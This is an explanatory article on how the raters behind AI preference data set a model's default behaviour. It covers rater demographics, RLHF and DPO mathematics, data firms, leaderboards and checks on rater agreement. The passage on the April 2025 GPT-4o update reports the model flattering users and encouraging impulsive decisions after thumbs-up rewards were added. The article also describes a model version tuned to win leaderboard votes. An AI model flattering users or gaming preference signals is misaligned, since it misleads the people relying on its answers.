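# Reference populations and default standards in preference data for AI training

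## What is a reference population, and how does preference data train a model?

A reference population is the group of people whose measurements or judgements a maker uses to set or check a product. For AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, this group is the raters who judge which of two or more answers to a prompt is better. Companies train their models partly on records of these judgements, called preference data. The raters therefore help to set the model's default, which is what a product does when nobody has asked for anything else. A user who asks a question without specifying tone, length or values gets the default.

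Which defaults enter AI models through the people who judge their answers, and how? How did other fields correct defaults they had built on one population, such as the card of a light-skinned woman that photo laboratories used to balance colour film, the crash dummy with a man's proportions, or the growth charts doctors use for children?

### Normal body temperature

The familiar figure for normal body temperature, 37 °C or 98.6 °F, comes from a reference population. In 1868 the German physician Carl Wunderlich published that average from more than a million readings of some 25,000 patients in Leipzig. Life expectancy at the time was 38 years, and untreated tuberculosis, syphilis and gum disease were widespread. Such infections may well have raised the average, as Protsiv, Ley and colleagues point out in *Decreasing human body temperature in the United States since the Industrial Revolution*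 (2020). Wunderlich also reported a range and noted that men and old people ran cooler than women and young adults, according to Bai (2023) in *Normal body temperature is personal, Stanford Medicine researchers find*, but only the average remained in common use.

Later measurements are lower. Bai describes a Stanford study that started with 618,306 readings from adult outpatients, excluded visits with diagnoses linked to extreme temperatures, and found an average of 97.9 °F (36.6 °C). It is less clear how groups differ. The Stanford researchers found that men were cooler than women. *Normal Body Temperature* (Geneva, Cuzzo and colleagues, 2019), a review of 36 studies, found no significant difference between the sexes, but found that adults aged 60 and over were cooler than younger adults by 0.23 °C.

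Thermometers also have defaults. One manual on Manuals.online gives a factory alarm threshold of 37.5 °C, which applies unless the owner changes it. The owner can set it anywhere from 33 to 40 °C in steps of 0.1 °C.

The international vocabulary of measurement, on the website of the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes calibration as having two steps. The user first compares an instrument's readings with known values from a measurement standard, keeping track of the uncertainty in both, and then uses that comparison to turn later readings into results. If a thermometer reads 37.3 °C in a bath held at exactly 37.0 °C, the user records the 0.3 °C excess and subtracts it from later readings near that temperature. Altering the thermometer itself would be adjustment, which the vocabulary distinguishes from calibration. A well-calibrated thermometer can establish that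 a patient's temperature is 36.2 °C, but calibration can't determine whether that is healthy for the patient, because the answer depends on whom the doctor compares the patient with.

Protsiv and colleagues had to determine whether old temperature readings were higher because old thermometers were poor or because people really were warmer. Among veterans of the American Civil War, those born earlier ran warmer than those born later, by about 0.02 °C per decade of birth. Doctors presumably took temperatures the same way whatever year a man was born, so faulty instruments would not produce that pattern. They conclude that the population itself had changed, which means a reference can go out of date even when every thermometer in use is accurate.

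### Descriptive references and prescriptive standards

Wunderlich's average is a descriptive reference, meaning a record of how a particular group is, or what it prefers, that doesn't imply others should match it. A prescriptive standard sets out how things should be, and may rest on a group chosen for that purpose. The word "normal" covers both. Berkley (2019), in *Measuring growth*, notes that how children "normally" grow can mean how they usually grow or how they should. In 2004, the World Health Organization (WHO) drew the same line between a reference, which is used to group and analyse data, and a standard, which embodies a norm or target and so permits a value judgement.

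In practice, people tend to treat a reference as a standard. WHO had once presented its reference values for body size as free of value judgements. De Onis and Habicht (1996) accepted this for simple comparisons between populations, but observed that in most screening and monitoring, people use the values as a level that ought to be met. This happens whenever a nurse or parent sees a gap between a child's size and the chart and asks what is wrong with the child, even if nobody has decided that the reference group is ideal.

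Something similar happened with temperature. Catherine Ley, lead author of the Stanford study, says in Bai's article that "we've used an average value to create a false dichotomy" between normal and abnormal. This dichotomy harms people who differ from the average. For *One size does not fit all* (2021), Diamond, Lye and colleagues had 96 adults around Vancouver take their temperature 14 times over two weeks. Each person's readings were fairly stable, but 77% of the participants averaged at least 0.55 °C below 37 °C. If someone's temperature rises from a usual 36.0 °C to 37.2 °C, it has risen by 1.2 °C, but a doctor who compares the reading with 37 °C will see a difference of only 0.2 °C. The sample was small, made up of volunteers, and not meant to estimate a population average, but it shows how much temperature can vary between healthy people. Julie Parsonnet, the Stanford study's senior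 author, tells Bai of an elderly mother-in-law whose serious heart infection went undiagnosed for weeks because her temperature never reached the usual cutoff for fever.

A prescriptive standard is not automatically safer than a descriptive reference, because someone must still justify the choice of group. Berkley warns that a descriptive reference drawn from an unhealthy population would set unhealthy targets, but also reports doubts about whether prescriptive growth standards fit every population.

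Preference data also makes it easy to treat a description as a standard. The training data might record that most of a particular group of raters preferred the gentler answer. The trained model then treats the gentler answer as better for every user.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Training begins with a base model, a language model that has learned to continue text but has not been trained on preferences. Developers usually fine-tune it first on example answers so that it replies to requests. The classic next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly.

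Suppose a prompt asks how to tell a manager that a deadline is impossible. The model being trained, or a close relative of it, writes two candidate responses, one a blunt sentence and the other a gentler approach. A rater compares them and marks a preference, often on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then commonly reduce the mark to a winner and a loser, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Lambert stresses that the winner is only better than the alternatives shown, and both responses may be wrong.

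The next step is aggregation, which combines several raters' judgements into one training signal. In the simplest method, developers put every comparison into one dataset and weight them all equally. Some also correct for differences between individual raters, though *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers do not always document or share how they decide this.

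The reward model learns from the pooled comparisons. It is usually an adapted language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The 2025 text of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the original form, in which each item has a hidden positive strength and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, gives

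$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the gentle answer scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about a 73% chance that a rater prefers the gentle answer. Equal scores give 50%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap between them, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another score.

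Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison has a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the gentle answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the blunt one. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss over many thousands of comparisons.

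In the last stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's answer. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The reward model scores answers in place of the raters, including answers to prompts that no rater saw.

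### What DPO and AI feedback change

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, which lets one write an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the trained model makes that answer than the starting model did. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) both put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting loss for a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ contains nothing except the two models' own probabilities:

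$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones, compared with the starting model. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) notes that DPO saves memory and computation. Little changes about the reference population, because the prompts, candidate responses and raters' choices are the same as under RLHF. The Bradley–Terry assumption is also the same.

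AI feedback is a bigger change, because a model does the judging, often by written rules, and its verdicts replace a rater's. The mathematics downstream stays the same, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* uses the word "oracle" for either a human or a scoring model. People are still involved indirectly, since they write the rules and produce the text and ratings used to train the judging model. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because it is expensive and hard to organize, and that nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models. For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a program can check the answers instead, and the correct one becomes the winner.

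### Where a population can enter

A particular group of people can leave its mark on the default at six points.

1. The base model's text. Some people wrote a great deal of it and others hardly any.
2. The prompts. Whoever writes or selects them decides which subjects the preferences cover.
3. The candidate responses. If both answers about the deadline are gentle, no rater can vote for bluntness.
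4. The raters. For the most popular models, Lambert writes, these are now professional workforces, which raises the question of how the workplace colours the judgements.
5. The instructions. The company that buys the data and the firm that supplies it agree on long documents of priorities and corner cases. These are prescriptive, so a rater's choice can reflect the company's idea of a good answer as much as the rater's own.
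6. The checks on raters. Companies may screen or score raters with gold labels, answers fixed in advance as correct, or compare them with a reference annotator, the person or group whose own answers serve as the test.

The checks can bring raters into line with whoever wrote the gold labels, but they don't show whether that person's judgement suits the people who will use the model. They also determine whose work is kept. Lambert describes contracts of about six weeks in which buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality.

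*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives strong evidence that a reward model gets some of its preferences from the base model it is built on. The paper compares reward models built on two families of base model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama leaned towards words of agency, roughly the values of competence and getting ahead, while those built on Gemma leaned towards words of communion, the values of warmth and belonging. The base models already differed in the same way before any rater had compared two answers. This contradicts a presumption behind RLHF listed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, that the only preferences in a reward model come from the data collected to train it. The result traces the bias to the base models but does not identify whose writing produced it.

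Outsiders have little information about the remaining entry points. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

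## Who supplies the judgements that models are trained on?

For a few years, developers reported who their raters were. The surveys of the raters behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's first preference datasets cover 183 people in total and are still the most detailed public evidence on commercial rater pools. Since about 2023, developers have published much less, while the sources of judgements have widened to include paid specialists, ordinary users and visitors to public leaderboards.

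### The pools of 2020 to 2022

In 2020 OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. It found raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling firms Scale and Lionbridge. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and 85% had a university degree. The researchers noted that the group leaned White and American. They argued that raters should include people from the groups a model will affect when the task is one where people might disagree about good behaviour.

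Google also acknowledged in *LaMDA* (2022), its account of an early conversational model, that its paid raters might not reflect its users. It wrote that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented because of how it had recruited the raters. The 116 people who labelled answers for safety judged them one at a time instead of comparing two.

OpenAI's next pool of contractors trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Among the 19 who answered a survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which cultural groups and topics they felt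 able to recognize sensitive speech, and took the answers into account.

The ethnicity figures from this survey may be misleading. More than half of the respondents called themselves Southeast Asian, but Filipinos, the only Southeast Asian nationality among them, made up less than a quarter. The published categories include none for South Asians, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the closest option.

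OpenAI's customers also contributed to this dataset by writing 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. They therefore chose most of the subjects, but contractors judged which answers were better. About 96% of the data was in English by an automatic count, and OpenAI thought the true share might be 99% or more. Ouyang and colleagues say that the training aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

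Anthropic's first pool of raters, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), was entirely American and had two groups. About 30 "select" workers, in daily contact with the researchers, came from Upwork and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A wider group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly and mostly tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming). They chose the more harmful of two answers, so red-teaming also produced preference data.

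| Pool | Survey answers | Nationality or country | Largest ethnic groups | Age | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarization (2020) | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% White, 24% Southeast Asian | 43% aged 20–29 | 85% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White | 74% under 35 | 89% |
| Anthropic, select workers (2022) | 28 | All in the US | 68% White, 11% Asian | 46% under 35 | 71% |
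| Anthropic, general workers (2022) | 115 | All in the US | 82% White, 9% Black | 25% under 35 | 64% |

With samples this small, one person can move a figure by five percentage points. The categories can also undercount some groups. Anthropic's survey recorded only two of its 143 respondents as Hispanic, while nearly one in five people in the United States is Hispanic. But the survey counted each respondent under a single category, so some Hispanic respondents may have chosen "White".

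Counting workers can also give a wrong picture of who supplied the data. Anthropic's select workers came in similar numbers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but those from Mechanical Turk, whom Anthropic paid by the task, produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. On average, each supplied roughly four to six times as many as a worker from Upwork. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can work out what share of the comparisons came from, for example, women or people over 45.

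Anthropic compared the workers in a larger red-teaming project with the US census. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 people in the United States, 307 of them from Mechanical Turk. Their ethnic makeup was close to that of the country as a whole, with 79% identifying as White against 75.8% in the census, but 66% held at least a college degree, about twice the census figure of 32.9%.

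### What developers disclose now

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the papers, technical reports and system cards (documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards) of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis checked each family's documents for answers to ten questions. The questions cover which goals the developer chose, who chose them and which goal takes priority when they conflict; how the developer hires and prepares raters and what it has them do; where the prompts come from; and how much preference data there is, how the developer filters and uses it, and whether it publishes any. Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete enough to meet the standards of open science).

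Developers disclose little about their raters. Among the documents in the audit, only OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 papers give the demographics of a rater pool. Meta described tests of grammar, reading and judgement for Llama 2, apparently for the people who wrote example answers. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons but neither described the raters nor said how many there were. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not say whether these include preference data. Chalkidis found no information about raters for Gemma or Qwen.

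Disclosure also declined for model families whose early documentation was good. OpenAI gave no new information about its raters for GPT-4 or later models. For Claude 2, Anthropic mentioned some human feedback in languages other than English but did not say how much. From Claude 3 onwards, it wrote that several "data work platforms" engage and manage the people who choose between answers. The Claude 4 document repeats this but does not explain how Anthropic used the choices. The GPT-5 document does not say whether OpenAI used any human preference data.

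Chalkidis suspects that commercial secrecy contributes to developers' silence about human raters, but gives more weight to other explanations: developers now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and they rely increasingly on AI feedback. Greater use of AI feedback would reduce the role of human raters, but it would not explain the silence about those who remain. Chalkidis also points to press reports since 2023 of large-scale outsourcing, mainly to poorer countries, which developers do not acknowledge in their documents.

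The audit covers only what companies published, so a developer that carefully balanced its rater pool but published nothing would score the same as one that never considered balance. It also misreads the InstructGPT paper in two places. Chalkidis reports that 53% of the raters were based in Southeast Asia, but that figure is the share who identified as Southeast Asian. The audit also says OpenAI's customers supplied preference data on about 41,000 prompts, but the customers wrote those prompts and hired contractors ranked the answers. Neither error affects the finding that disclosure declined.

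Academic reporting on raters, by contrast, improved between 2018 and 2025, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers from the main language technology conferences. A language model extracted the details, after tests showed that it matched a human-made reference about as well as human readers matched one another. Papers still often omit raters' social background, language proficiency and pay, and the gaps are worst in studies that evaluate models. Some research datasets, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, describe their raters in detail, but they don't show who rates for the companies.

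Even a well-described pool of raters can influence models built by other companies. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 raters, and Meta included them in the training data for Llama 2's reward models. Some Americans on Mechanical Turk who worked for Anthropic thus helped set the default of Meta's model. Both developers also used data from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote answers up or down. Those voters were judging answers for other readers of the site, and nobody surveyed them.

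### Data firms and their specialists

Developers now seem to get most of their paid human judgements through data firms, which recruit and manage the raters. The best documented is Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 as a recruitment service for engineers. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the company's own count of about 30,000 professionals working through it each week. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* gives a figure of more than five million experts, but that covers everyone in Mercor's network. If both figures are right, fewer than one in a hundred of them works in a given week.

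Some of this work now pays far more than it once did. Anthropic's red-teamers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms now recruit specialists at $100 an hour or more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that doctors, lawyers and engineers teach and grade models, and that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys. These advertised rates are for scarce skills and do not show the typical wage.

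Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes who takes such work: professionals who have been laid off or may be, writers without enough work, full-time employees with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find a job. It is journalism, without a sample or percentages, but it suggests that the job market helps determine who judges the answers.

One worker in the 凤凰网 feature, who uses the pseudonym Katya, had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer until AI took over much of that work. On Katya's first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, wrote ideal answers, and listed in detail what made an answer ideal. Managers called the customer only "the client" and never told Katya whose model the work was for. The project ended without warning within days.

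Writing such criteria gives a rater more influence than choosing between two answers, because a developer can apply the same list to any number of later answers. It also changes what the developer is buying, since a lawyer who lists what a sound contract must contain draws on the standards of a profession. The lawyer's age or nationality may matter little, but the country whose law the lawyer knows matters a great deal. Questions of manner are different. On the second project, Katya graded real conversations between users and a chatbot, partly on whether the tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Contractors with no stated connection to Vietnam decided what tone was suitable for a learner in Hanoi.

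Several developers may also be drawing on the same people. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that leading AI laboratories and other businesses use one expert network and the same evaluation methods. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reports that Mercor helps Nvidia develop its open models, and its *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese model developers as clients. However, Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of a security breach.

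If rival companies share a supplier, their models could share a reference population, and a user who disliked one model's default would find much the same default elsewhere. Nobody has shown that this happens, and each client can ask for different specialists and write its own instructions. Mercor also has competitors, including Scale AI and Surge AI. Testing the idea would require records of who worked on which model, which the firms keep private. Workers also have reason to stay quiet, and most of those in the 凤凰网 feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

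### Users who click approval buttons

ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside its answers. A developer can turn these clicks into a reward, even though each click rates a single answer and doesn't compare answers as a hired rater would.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The following week, it wrote that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It said that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

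OpenAI's admission is good evidence that users' clicks can change a released model, because the company was describing its own product and speaking against its own interest. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and did not publish a test that separated their effects.

The episode also complicates the idea that a more representative pool would produce better defaults. The people who clicked were ChatGPT's own users, so in one sense they were as close as a pool could be to the population the product serves. But they judged each answer when they received it, when praise is pleasant and bad advice has not yet had consequences. They also chose whether to click, and OpenAI has not published what share of users do or how they differ from the rest.

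### Voters on public leaderboards

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. A high ranking is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to build models that voters like.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for its Maverick model, enough for second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. It published some of the contests, in which the experimental version tended to write long, excitable answers full of emoji. When LMArena added the downloadable Maverick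 a few days later, that version placed 32nd.

Voters' tastes had evidently shaped a model that most users never received. No public record shows that votes changed the Llama 4 that Meta released, so the leaderboard case is weaker than the GPT-4o one. The practice appears to go beyond a single entry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the release, which would let a company keep whichever one voters preferred. In the paper's own experiment, adding arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test built from arena prompts. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

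Little is known about the voters. The site's founders did not publish a survey of voters' age, education or nationality. They wrote in 2024 that they expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. About 77% of the prompts at that time were in English.

### How raters compare with users

No developer has published descriptions of both its raters and its users for the same year, so any comparison has to set the rater pools of 2022 beside the users of 2025. The two groups differ most by country. All of Anthropic's documented raters lived in the United States, while in September 2025 Anthropic reported that the United States accounted for a little over a fifth of Claude use, with India second at about 7%.

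*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of consumer accounts by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues for OpenAI, covered a service with about 700 million weekly users. It found that among adults who had given their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages. In the InstructGPT survey, 26% of raters were aged 18 to 24, compared with only two of the 143 people in Anthropic's two groups. OpenAI's raters were young compared with the general population, but they may have been older than the people who now use ChatGPT most. They matched users more closely on gender. The InstructGPT raters were divided almost evenly, and by mid-2025 slightly more than half of ChatGPT users whose first names suggest a gender had typically feminine names.

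Raters should be compared with users as well as with the public, because the two groups differ in education. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 34% of American adults had tried ChatGPT, including about half of those with a degree. If a third of adults have a degree, as in the census figure that Anthropic used, graduates make up roughly half of the Americans who have tried it. Graduates made up 66% of Anthropic's red-teamers, which is twice their share of the adult population but only about a third above their estimated share of people who have tried ChatGPT. A developer that matched its raters to the census would make them less like its current users and more like people who have not yet taken up the product. Whether users or the public are the right reference population depends on whom the default is supposed to serve.

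No such comparison is possible for the specialists of 2025 and 2026, because neither the data firms nor their clients have published a survey of them. Recruiting by credentials presumably raises the share of graduates further, and it suits some uses better than others. An attorney paid $400 an hour may be the right judge of a contract, but Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts were unrelated to paid work. Many questions are about the user's health, studies or a message to a friend, and the public record does not show who judges those answers.

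## Whose judgement decides that a rater is right?

To decide which raters to keep after hiring them, companies need something to compare the raters' answers with. They can use the correct answer for an arithmetic problem, but a question of tact may not have one, so they often compare the rater's answers with those of another person, called the reference annotator.

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, used a typical set of checks on its raters. The 14 raters labelled the sentiment of comments instead of choosing between answers, but the same checks work for preference data. The researchers admitted only people who reached a set level of agreement in a qualification round, and all 14 did. They then mixed examples with gold labels into the work, at a rate of 2%. Raters who fell below the threshold had to stop, retrain on ambiguous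 cases and qualify again. Two raters labelled each comment. When they disagreed, a senior colleague or a small panel chose the final gold label.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their raters

To choose raters for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used their own judgement as the test. They first did two tasks themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. The tasks were to flag sensitive text, defined as text likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and to rank several answers to a prompt by quality. The researchers also graded candidates' own written answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked candidates to assess how well they could recognize sensitive speech. They set no strict pass mark but looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tasks and a grade of 6 on the writing.

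The researchers might not have reached 75% agreement with one another. In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, although the task was different. A candidate could miss the threshold while disagreeing with the researchers about as often as they disagreed with each other.

It is unclear how much difference the screening made. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This suggests that screening was not needed to get the main result, though InstructGPT was so much better that most people would probably have noticed. The comparison provides little evidence about sensitive prompts, where the screening was supposed to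 matter most.

Written instructions also determined which choices were right. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who chose the more helpful but slightly riskier answer would have been right in the first phase and usually wrong in the second.

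Some instructions to raters may have shaped how InstructGPT answers by default. OpenAI told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this taught the model to hedge too much. When a test prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer but many theories.

Anthropic's researchers selected raters by their writing rather than filtering them by agreement, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They read samples from about 20 of the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They banned a few people for very poor work, but mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that variety and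 the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the raters', they agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between two answers. Anthropic had avoided judging raters by whether they shared its researchers' preferences, but the researchers' taste in writing still decided which raters stayed, and that may have favoured some kinds of people over others.

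### What agreement measures

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

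Suppose two raters each label 100 answers as harmful or harmless, and each calls 50 of them harmful. They would agree on 50 answers by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

Now suppose that each rater calls only 10 of the 100 answers harmful, and they agree on only one of those. They also both call 81 answers harmless, so their raw agreement is 82%. Chance alone would also produce 82% agreement, (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0. This pair agrees more often than the first, but nothing suggests that they recognize the same harm.

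If every choice were between two answers that were equally likely to win, the two companies' agreement rates of 73% and 63% would correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.26. The sentiment study required a kappa of at least 0.65.

Two rounds of labelling can also produce similar totals while disagreeing on many items. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) relabelled 400 items from Anthropic's published dataset to check its first labels. The first round had 184 answers marked unhelpful and the second had 183, but kappa was only 0.50, which implies that the two rounds gave different labels to roughly 120 of the 400 items. In one disputed answer, the model said it wouldn't say it was for the Black Lives Matter movement, because it would prefer less confrontation.

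High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. Anthropic's raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. If raters all make the same mistake, their kappa, a measure of agreement, goes up.

A company that treats kappa as a measure of quality can easily raise it by removing the raters who disagree. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of argument-quality datasets, found three whose creators excluded raters for being inconsistent with the others. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that this practice silences minorities and typically leaves a Western, White and male perspective. The claim about silencing minorities is sound wherever the question has no single right answer, but which perspective remains depends on who is in the pool. Americans, for example, were a minority of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey.

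### Error or real difference

Researchers need a way to decide which disagreements are mistakes. The interview guide in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) defines an error as a label that departs from the written guidelines, and calls a case subjective if the correct label depends on personal values, feelings, tastes or opinions. These definitions work well when the guidelines cover the case, but they make the guideline writers' judgement the standard. If a rater departs from the guidelines because they seem wrong, the label still counts as an error.

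*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement between raters by its cause. Disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions is noise, and researchers can reduce it by fixing the task. If raters disagree because they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, the disagreement is signal that researchers should record and study.

Most disagreement between raters in preference data seems not to come from carelessness alone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Most of the InstructGPT data cannot be analysed this way, because OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison.

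The pattern of disagreement can help identify its cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation due to the item, the rater, the relationship between the two, and the occasion. If everyone struggles with the same items, it is reasonable to assume that each item has one right answer and that some are hard. If one rater is stricter about everything, a developer can correct for it. But if certain people differ on certain subjects, averaging their answers would throw away information about what they think. In the paper's data, the pattern was closer to real differences between raters than to a single shared truth.

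Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how this was done for Community Alignment, a large multilingual preference dataset. Raters were given attention tests and asked to justify 28% of their choices in writing. More than 350 people were removed, including those who repeatedly gave poor justifications, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. A rater with an unusual preference could stay by giving a sensible reason for it. The method is still biased, because some people with real preferences are bad at explaining them.

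### Why a rater's judgement should count

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) argues that developers can't know how to check raters until they decide why the raters' judgements should count. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave. Each role calls for different raters and different checks.

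| Role of the rater | Whom to recruit | How to check them | How to combine their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | The designers' gold labels, and agreement between raters | One verdict per item, with disagreement treated as error |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Agreement between raters | One verdict, usually the majority's |
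| Give evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of raters on each side |
| Hold authority as representatives | A random, representative group | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

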